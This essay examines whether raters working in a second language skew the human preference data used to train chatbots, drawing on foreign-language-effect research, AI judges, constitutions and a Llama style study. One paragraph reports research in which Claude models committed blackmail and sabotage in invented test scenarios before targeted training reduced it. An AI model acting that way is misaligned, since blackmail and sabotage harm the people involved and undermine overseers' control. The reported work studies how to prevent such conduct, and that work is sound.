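Companies also screen their raters. According to Lodoen and Orchard, OpenAI screened for annotators who agreed with one another. Anthropic selected people who wrote well, hypothesising that they would also be better judges of helpfulness and harm. A writing test in English probably favours fluent raters, who may be less prone to the foreign-language effect, although the evidence on proficiency is weak.

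Screening raters by how often they agree with the majority is better at catching those who guess than those who lean toward one kind of answer. On half the items in a hypothetical test, 20% of first-language raters pick A, and on the other half 80% do. A typical first-language rater agrees with the majority 80% of the time. A second-language rater who leans toward A agrees 75% of the time on the first half and 84% on the second, for an average just under 80%. A rater who guesses on a fifth of the items agrees 74% of the time. To find the lean, a developer would have to check whether a rater's disagreements with the majority mostly favour the same kind of answer.

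### AI judges and written principles

AI feedback replaces some human comparisons. In Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI project, an AI model used written principles to choose the more harmless of two answers, while people compared answers for helpfulness. An AI judge can still pick up a tendency from second-language raters if its training included their ratings or if developers tuned it to match their labels.

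AI judges that do not share the lean would dilute it. Suppose they supply two-thirds of the comparisons and people supply the rest, with 70% of those people working in a second language. The share picking the list of mixtures would then rise from 20% to only 21.2%, and the gap would move from −1.39 to −1.31. If the judges had learned the lean from the same raters, replacing the raters with them would not dilute it.

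Developers now also train models on explanations of how they should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from committing blackmail and sabotage in invented scenarios. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, after an AI judge had removed those in which the model misbehaved. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the transcripts with Anthropic's RLHF reward model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations, so a reward model's faults can get into training data that no rater has touched.

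A different kind of data, conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, worked much better. Claude wrote the user's questions and drafted the replies, then rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The rate fell to about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting.

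A model wrote these conversations and no crowd worker had to choose anything, so a rater's language could affect them only through that model's earlier training. This is good reason to expect raters to have less influence than in 2022. But the experiments measured blackmail and sabotage, which raters would presumably condemn in any language. They don't show whether training on principles would also override a lean in the ratings on a contested question, such as how much to tell people about poisonous gas.

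Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on Claude's behaviour, with which all other training should be consistent. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026, the company reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. One reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

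Values of this kind constrain a model less than detailed rules do. Harm minimization favours withholding the list of mixtures, while human agency favours giving it. Something in training has to set the balance, possibly human ratings. Models also don't yet follow the document in full. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models had compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values.

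### How much training still uses human picks

The leading developers do not appear to publish what share of their training data comes from human ratings. The best clue comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who report that at the time of Claude 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, the vast majority of the data for making Claude helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF data from chats. They do not say how many of the preferences in that data came from people rather than AI judges. Anthropic has since added the material based on the constitution, but its 2026 system card still lists preference selection among the tasks it obtains through data-work platforms. Crowd ratings are therefore less important than they were, but still in use.

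Ordinary users also provide preference ratings. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen that asks the user to choose between two responses, and they presume that OpenAI uses these choices to train a reward model. A student in Cairo who chats in English is reading in a second language, as a paid rater might be, but she gets no guidelines, training or screening, and surveys of data workers would not count her.

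### Traces of Nigerian English

Raters' language can affect a trained model only if training preserves some trace of the raters. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for such a trace in the prose of Meta's Llama models. In March 2024, Scale AI closed its annotation platform Remotasks to workers in Nigeria. Meta had released Llama 2 about eight months earlier, and it released Llama 3.1 four months after the closure. If Nigerian annotators worked on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.1, their English might have influenced the prose of only the older model.

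Chooi gave two standard sets of prompts to the chat version of each model and to its base version, which had not yet had any human feedback. Chooi then counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in the responses and compared the counts with those in collections of Nigerian and American writing, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

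| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The difference in the last column grew by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and shrank by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. Chooi gives no confidence intervals for these changes. Both chat models were further from both kinds of English than their base versions were, but Llama 2 moved less far from Nigerian English than from American English. Chooi describes this as Llama 2 moving toward Nigerian English, which is true only relative to American English.

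The word pairs are more suggestive. Llama 2's chat version favoured "it is" and "is not", while Llama 3.1's favoured "it's a" and "it's not". Most Nigerians learn English at school, where teachers stress formal usage, and Nigerian writers tend to avoid contractions. But the Nigerian and American collections contain different kinds of writing, as Chooi acknowledges, and formal documents have fewer contractions than stories in any country.

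The word "delve" fits the theory less well. Some commentators have blamed its popularity in AI writing on Nigerian annotators, and it was about four times as common in the Nigerian texts as in the American ones. But in samples of similar size, Llama 3.1's chat version used it 12 times and Llama 2's used it seven times. Chooi draws no firm conclusion from such small counts.

It is also uncertain whether Nigerians worked on Llama 2. Chooi infers that they did from Scale AI's position in the industry and Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company. Even if they did, the style may not have come from their preferences, because annotators also write sample answers for models to imitate. The study is weak evidence that annotators can affect a model's writing style, and it did not test whether they affect its judgments about harm.

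### Models that answer differently in different languages

Language models often give different answers to the same moral question in different languages, which can look like a foreign-language effect inherited from raters. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave three models nine dilemmas in up to six languages. In one dilemma, an engineer must choose between attending his best friend's wedding and fixing a bug that threatens customers' privacy. The models' verdicts varied considerably with the language, and their Russian and English verdicts often differed even though they reasoned well in both languages.

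These experiments give the same model prompts in different languages, after the raters have finished their work. To detect an effect of the raters' language, researchers would have to vary the language the raters worked in while keeping the prompt the same. If raters in Nairobi tended to prefer fuller answers when they worked in English, the model might give fuller answers in English, in Swahili or in both. Comparing its English and Swahili answers would not show how it would have answered if the raters had worked in Swahili.

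Several other causes could explain the differences. One is that models are worse at some languages. Khandelwal and colleagues found that two of the three models they tested reasoned no better than chance in Hindi. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* reports the least bias in English and the most in Hindi and Swahili, and the researchers accept that weaker reasoning ability in those languages could account for the pattern.

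Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested whether models might be matching local opinion instead. They compared the verdicts of 13 models with UniMoral's human judgments from speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. A model that had absorbed the views of Hindi speakers should have scored higher in Hindi.

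The models' explanations also do not resemble the human effect, in which people give more utilitarian answers in their weaker language. Farid and colleagues analysed one model's explanations and found that utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in five of the six languages. In Hindi, the language in which the models matched human judgments least, reasoning from duty was the most common.

The language in which a model reasons can matter more than the language of the question. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately, for example by having a model read a story in English and reason about it in Chinese. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese. Across nine models, changing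 the reasoning language shifted the rate of harsh verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the story's language.

Raters could still be responsible for some of these differences. A developer might hire Chinese speakers to rate Chinese answers and Americans to rate English ones, and the two groups might have different standards. But none of these studies recorded or varied who rated the models' answers. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses back to training data to find the texts behind the models' reasoning, but they did not examine the raters' influence.

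To isolate the raters' influence, researchers could have the bilingual raters in the proposed test compare pairs of answers. They could then train one copy of a reward model on the first-language picks and another on the second-language picks, and compare the score gaps each copy assigns to new pairs. Repeating the training several times on each set of picks would show how much the gaps vary by chance. If the two copies differed by more than that, the researchers could use each to train a language model and count how often the two models gave different answers to contested questions. Chooi proposes a similar experiment for style, in which different communities of annotators would train identical base models.

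## Which language's judgment should count

If two such models gave different answers, a developer would still have to choose between them. A shift in ratings is an error only if it moves raters away from a right answer, and contested texts rarely have a known right answer, so the developer needs some other reason to trust one set of ratings. There are arguments for trusting people more in their second language, for trusting them more in their first, and for doubting that either answer reveals a settled value.

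### A less biased judge

The argument for the second language starts with framing effects, which almost everyone considers mistakes and which shrank in the early experiments when people used a second language. Grant, Pan and colleagues report a benefit for memory too in *Foreign Language Reduces False Memories by Increasing Memory Monitoring*. Some people infer from such results that using a foreign language reduces bias in general. If it does, then when a person answers a moral question differently in their two languages, the second-language answer is more likely to be right.

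McFarlane and colleagues suggest that a foreign language could serve as a nudge, a feature of the setting that influences a decision without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. Someone might make it a rule to think through important decisions in a non-native language, or a couple might discuss in Spanish whether to bid for a house. The public could benefit too, since bilinguals object less to eating insects or drinking recycled water when asked in their non-native language.

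The argument is weakest where it moves from framing effects to moral judgment. The disease problem describes the same outcomes in two ways, so anyone who responds differently to the two descriptions has made a mistake, whatever their values. But if someone refuses to push the man in the footbridge dilemma when asked in Spanish and agrees when asked in English, nothing in the story shows that refusing was the mistake. Dias Costa objects that using "five over one" as the benchmark of rationality begs the question. McFarlane and colleagues similarly concede that calling disgust at recycled water irrational is itself a value judgment. *Beyond the foreign language effect* lists weaker superstition alongside milder judgments of crime. Weaker superstition is plainly an improvement, but judging a murder less severely is an improvement only if people judged it too harshly before.

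Some errors also become more common in a foreign language. In *People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language*, Muda, Pennycook and colleagues (2023) ran two preregistered experiments in which 570 proficient bilinguals judged news headlines in both languages. False headlines seemed more believable in the foreign language, while true ones seemed equally or less believable. Participants were worse at telling the two apart, not just more inclined to believe headlines, so telling them to be more suspicious would not solve the problem. However, *Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does* reports two experiments with university students that found no difference between languages.

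The Moses illusion is another example. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Dhaene, Dirix and colleagues (2021), in *Moses or Noah?*, tracked people's eyes as they read such questions. Participants missed more than half of the errors overall, and more in the foreign language than in the native one. Fernandes, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *The how and the when of semantic illusions*, found that such illusions occurred regardless of language among speakers of Portuguese and German. A foreign language may not always make people miss more errors, but neither study suggests that it makes them more alert.

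Hu and colleagues also cite evidence of more acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. In two of three experiments, Italian speakers deciding whether adjectives such as "extroverted" described them said yes slightly more often in English, even when they knew the words. A safety rater with this tendency would lean towards "harmful" if asked whether a text is harmful, and towards "acceptable" if asked whether it is acceptable. A developer could easily check for this by asking half of the raters the first question and the other half the second.

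McFarlane and colleagues accept that a second language may help with some tasks and hurt with others, and they call a change of setting that makes decisions worse "sludge". They expect using a second language as a nudge to work best when all the relevant facts are visible from the start, and doubt that it helps when important features are easy to miss. This is a reasonable defence of the nudge but a poor reason to prefer second-language ratings, because searching a long answer for one dangerous sentence is more like noticing the wrong name in the Moses question than like weighing 200 lives against 600.

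### A thinner set of reasons

Dias Costa argues the opposite. Thinking in a second language takes effort and leaves people with fewer words for what they mean. Explaining that one man died so that five could live takes little more than arithmetic, but explaining why nobody may use him to stop the trolley takes ideas about rights and about the difference between doing harm and allowing it. People short of words therefore fall back on counting outcomes. On this view, they also lose information when their emotions weaken, because revulsion can alert a person that something is wrong.

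She illustrates this with a hospital ethics committee deciding in English whether to withdraw a patient's life support. The patient's family speaks little Portuguese, and an interpreter translates for the mother. As time runs short, the committee's reasons narrow to bed-days saved and probabilities, and it hears the mother's account of duty and promise late and in fragments. The committee reopens the question only after a bilingual clinician restates the mother's reasons in the mother's own language and then translates them.

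Dias Costa's account is a theory, and nobody has yet tested its predictions with the scoring method she proposes. She expects people who find the second language harder to process to give thinner justifications, even if their choices stay the same. This loss should be smaller for better readers and larger for dilemmas that involve physical force, and a distracting task should make justifications thinner in the native language too. She also reads some of the existing evidence generously. She cites Muda, Pieńkosz and colleagues' *The moral foreign language effect is stable across presentation modalities* among the studies showing that the effect persists when researchers account for culture, but that paper reports "no consistent effects" of language on moral judgments.

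This account is hard to turn into a general distrust of second-language raters, because a rater who reads English without effort and has all the words she needs should lose nothing by using it. A different problem is that Venetian speakers showed the same shift in a regional language they had known since infancy.

Dias Costa can answer both objections, because her account depends on effort and vocabulary rather than on whether a language is foreign. The Venetian shift was larger among people who knew the language less well, and someone may speak a language at home for decades without discussing abstract rights in it. But this answer changes the conclusion, because it favours the language in which a person can reason most fully. For a rater in Nairobi who did all her schooling in English, that may well be English.

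A rater may also know exactly why an answer is wrong but lack the English to explain it. This does not matter if her job is only to click a button. Dias Costa, however, suggests that what is harder to say is also harder to notice. Researchers could test this by having people read a text in English and explain their verdict in their first language, then comparing their reasons with those of people who also read the text in their first language. If the reasons were equally full, the difficulty would lie only in explaining them in English.

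### No settled answer in either language

The third argument starts from the claim that a text's language has no bearing on whether the act it describes is wrong. If a person's verdict changes with the language, at least one of the verdicts is mistaken. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, make the general point that incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. They argue that without an independent way to tell which is correct, we cannot know which to trust, if either.

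People contradict themselves even when the language stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 native English speakers the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Between the two sessions, 10% crossed the scale's midpoint on the footbridge dilemma, and 20% did on another dilemma. In *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 people, Landy, Lemli and colleagues also found that which of two acts people judged more moral could depend on how researchers asked.

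Most foreign-language experiments cannot show how many people would answer differently in the other language, because each person answers in only one. If 20% would push the man in their first language and 25% in their second, 5% might switch to pushing, or 15% might switch to pushing while 10% switch to refusing. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong criticize earlier research on moral framing for the same limitation in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and test each person under both wordings instead.

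The claim that language is irrelevant can be challenged. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research, acknowledges that calling a factor morally irrelevant is already part of a moral theory, though some factors seem irrelevant on almost any theory. The language of a text does seem irrelevant to how dangerous it is, since a recipe for poisonous gas works equally well in Tagalog. But language often affects how offensive a text is. An English insult and its closest Tagalog equivalent may differ in force, so a rater can judge them differently without contradicting herself. A language can also bring a community's customs to mind, as English did for the Chinese speakers in Britain whom Hu and colleagues tested. British customs are arguably the right standard for a text written for British readers.

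Some instability does not mean that people have no values. A bathroom scale that varies by a kilogram from day to day can still distinguish a child from an adult. On the footbridge dilemma, nine out of ten people stayed on the same side over a week. The argument against trusting either language is convincing for verdicts that change between languages when the question is the same, but it gives no reason to doubt the many verdicts that don't change.

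### What value learning could aim at

Methods for eliciting people's moral preferences for use in AI rely on the assumption that people's responses are stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) questions that assumption. Where responses are not stable, a developer needs a target other than the answer the rater happened to give.

A developer could train only on judgments that raters give in both their first and second languages. This would remove many careless answers as well as effects of language, but it would also remove the contested cases, where a model most needs guidance. The remaining judgments could still be wrong, because a rater can hold the same prejudice in both languages.

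The developer could instead aim for reflective judgment. Philosophers often test moral views by seeking reflective equilibrium, revising their verdicts on particular cases or their general principles until the two fit together. A rater could do something simpler by reviewing her two verdicts and her reasons for each before giving a final answer. That answer might still depend on the language she reflects in, which the developer could test by assigning that language at random. If the final answers were much the same in both groups, the dependence on language would have largely disappeared.

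A third target is the distribution of views. For the earlier borderline text, which 60% of raters would call harmful in their first language and 45% in their second, the developer could train a model to predict both figures instead of a single label. This keeps all the information, but a chatbot still has to answer or refuse, so somebody must decide how to combine the figures. Equal weights give 52.5%, a narrow majority for "harmful". If the developer pools the ratings without regard to language, and three-quarters of them are in the second language, the figure falls to just under 49%. Pooling therefore also weights the languages, by their shares of the ratings, which depend on whom the developer hired.

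Reflection seems the best of these targets for a small number of important cases, because it lets raters correct themselves. It is too slow for hundreds of thousands of comparisons, where predicting the distribution at least avoids presenting a close split as settled.

### One text, two verdicts

In the earlier example, a chatbot explains how to read a girlfriend's messages without her noticing. A rater from Manila might call the answer acceptable in English and harmful in Tagalog.

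Someone who trusts the second language would keep the rater's English verdict of "acceptable", but would have to explain what went wrong with her judgment in Tagalog. Perhaps the text reminded her of a cruel former boyfriend, and she judged him instead of the answer. Without a mistake like this, feeling less in English does not make her English verdict more accurate.

Someone persuaded by Dias Costa would keep "harmful" and expect her to have better reasons for it. In English she might write only that the answer could help someone find out about an affair. In Tagalog she might add that the girlfriend has not agreed to this and that a controlling partner could use it to track her. That would be good evidence for "harmful", since she had overlooked two relevant facts in English. The facts matter here rather than the language, so if she had noticed them only in English, the English verdict would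 deserve more trust.

Someone who trusts neither verdict would first ask whether language caused the change. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports that annotators contradicted their own earlier labels about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Suppose raters judge 1,000 texts once in each language, in random order. At that rate, they would change about 250 labels by chance, roughly 125 in each direction. If they call 175 texts harmful only in their first language and 125 harmful only in English, language probably accounts for about 50 of the 175. So the rater would probably have changed her mind about any one of those 175 texts, including the answer about the girlfriend's messages, even without the switch in language.

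The developer can learn from the totals that raters are more lenient in English, but should not conclude from one rater's two labels that English misled her. It makes sense to show her both labels and ask for a final one with a reason. If she still cannot decide, the label should show that the text is contested.

### Options for a rating program

The options differ in cost, and the case for each depends on which of the three arguments a developer finds convincing.

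| Option | Main cost | Strongest support |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the first language | Translating every text and the rulebook | The first language gives fuller reasons |
| Record language background | A few questions per rater | All three arguments |
| Rate contested items in both languages | Extra ratings and translation for those items | Neither language is privileged |
| Ask for reasons | Several minutes per item | Fuller reasons, reflective judgment |
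| Model language as a rater variable | Some raters must work in both languages | Neither language is privileged |

Moving all rating into raters' first languages is the most expensive option and the easiest to get wrong. A translator may soften a threat, and nobody can judge how offensive an English slur is from its Tagalog translation. For raters who studied in English, their first language might not be the one they reason best in. Dias Costa recommends using the first language only at decisive stages of a discussion. A rating program could do something similar by keeping the text in English and letting raters read the rulebook and write comments in the language they prefer.

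Recording language background takes little effort and commits the developer to nothing. The record should include each rater's languages, how well they read each one, and which one they used for each item. Datasets such as DICES and PRISM already attach details like age and nationality to ratings, but Arzberger and colleagues point out that such fixed details do not show which part of a person's background mattered for a particular judgment. A language record has the same limitation.

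Rating in both languages becomes affordable if it is limited to contested items. Suppose a project has 10,000 comparisons and raters split closely on 2,000 of them. At a dollar per rating, excluding translation, one more rating of each contested item costs $2,000, compared with $10,000 for the whole set. The developer should also have raters repeat some items in the same language to see how often their judgments change anyway.

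Asking raters for reasons takes time. Arzberger and colleagues' workers took 32 minutes on average to reflect on their backgrounds and complete two rounds of labeling. At £9 an hour, that comes to about £2.40 per round. Some also found the reflection emotionally demanding. Asking for a one-sentence reason would cost much less, but it could introduce its own bias. Dias Costa cites a study in which groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, and she suspects arguments about outcomes are easier to state aloud. If she is right, asking raters to justify their labels in English could push them towards giving outcomes more weight. Dias Costa's remedy, prompts about duties, rights and promises, might push them the other way. It would be safer to collect the label first and then invite reasons in any language, with a neutral question.

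The last option builds language into the reward model. For pairs in which A is the fuller answer and B the more cautious one, the formula for a rater's choice would become

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + δL)))

where L is 1 if the rater worked in a second language and 0 if she worked in her first. The term δ is the lean towards fuller answers in the second language. If the second language multiplied the odds of picking A by 1.34, δ would be ln(1.34), or about 0.29. Training would estimate δ along with the scores. The developer could then set L to 0 to predict first-language preferences, to 1 to predict second-language preferences, or to something in between.

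This doesn't settle which language should count, but it makes the choice explicit and shows how much it matters. Some raters would have to work in both languages, as in the randomized test proposed earlier, for δ to measure the effect of language rather than other differences between groups of raters. A single δ also assumes that the lean is equally strong for poisons, ethnic jokes and medical advice, which is unlikely.

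### Excluding second-language raters

None of the three arguments supports hiring only native speakers of English. If second-language judgment is less biased, a company that did so would exclude its better judges. If it is thinner, the remedy is to give raters more time and choose the language better, and all eight of Dias Costa's safeguards change the procedure rather than the people. If neither language is privileged, there is no reason to prefer native speakers' judgments.

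Excluding second-language raters would take work away from people because of an average effect that is small in students and has not been measured in raters. It would also remove knowledge that a project needs, such as a Delhi rater's familiarity with "presstitute". Exclusion can also happen unintentionally. Arzberger and colleagues excluded two participants whose non-English responses they could not reliably interpret, and a commercial project that requires written reasons in English could lose many more raters that way.

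The damage would be hard to see in the data. With fewer countries and backgrounds represented, the remaining raters would probably agree more often, and a developer who judges quality by agreement would mistake that for an improvement.
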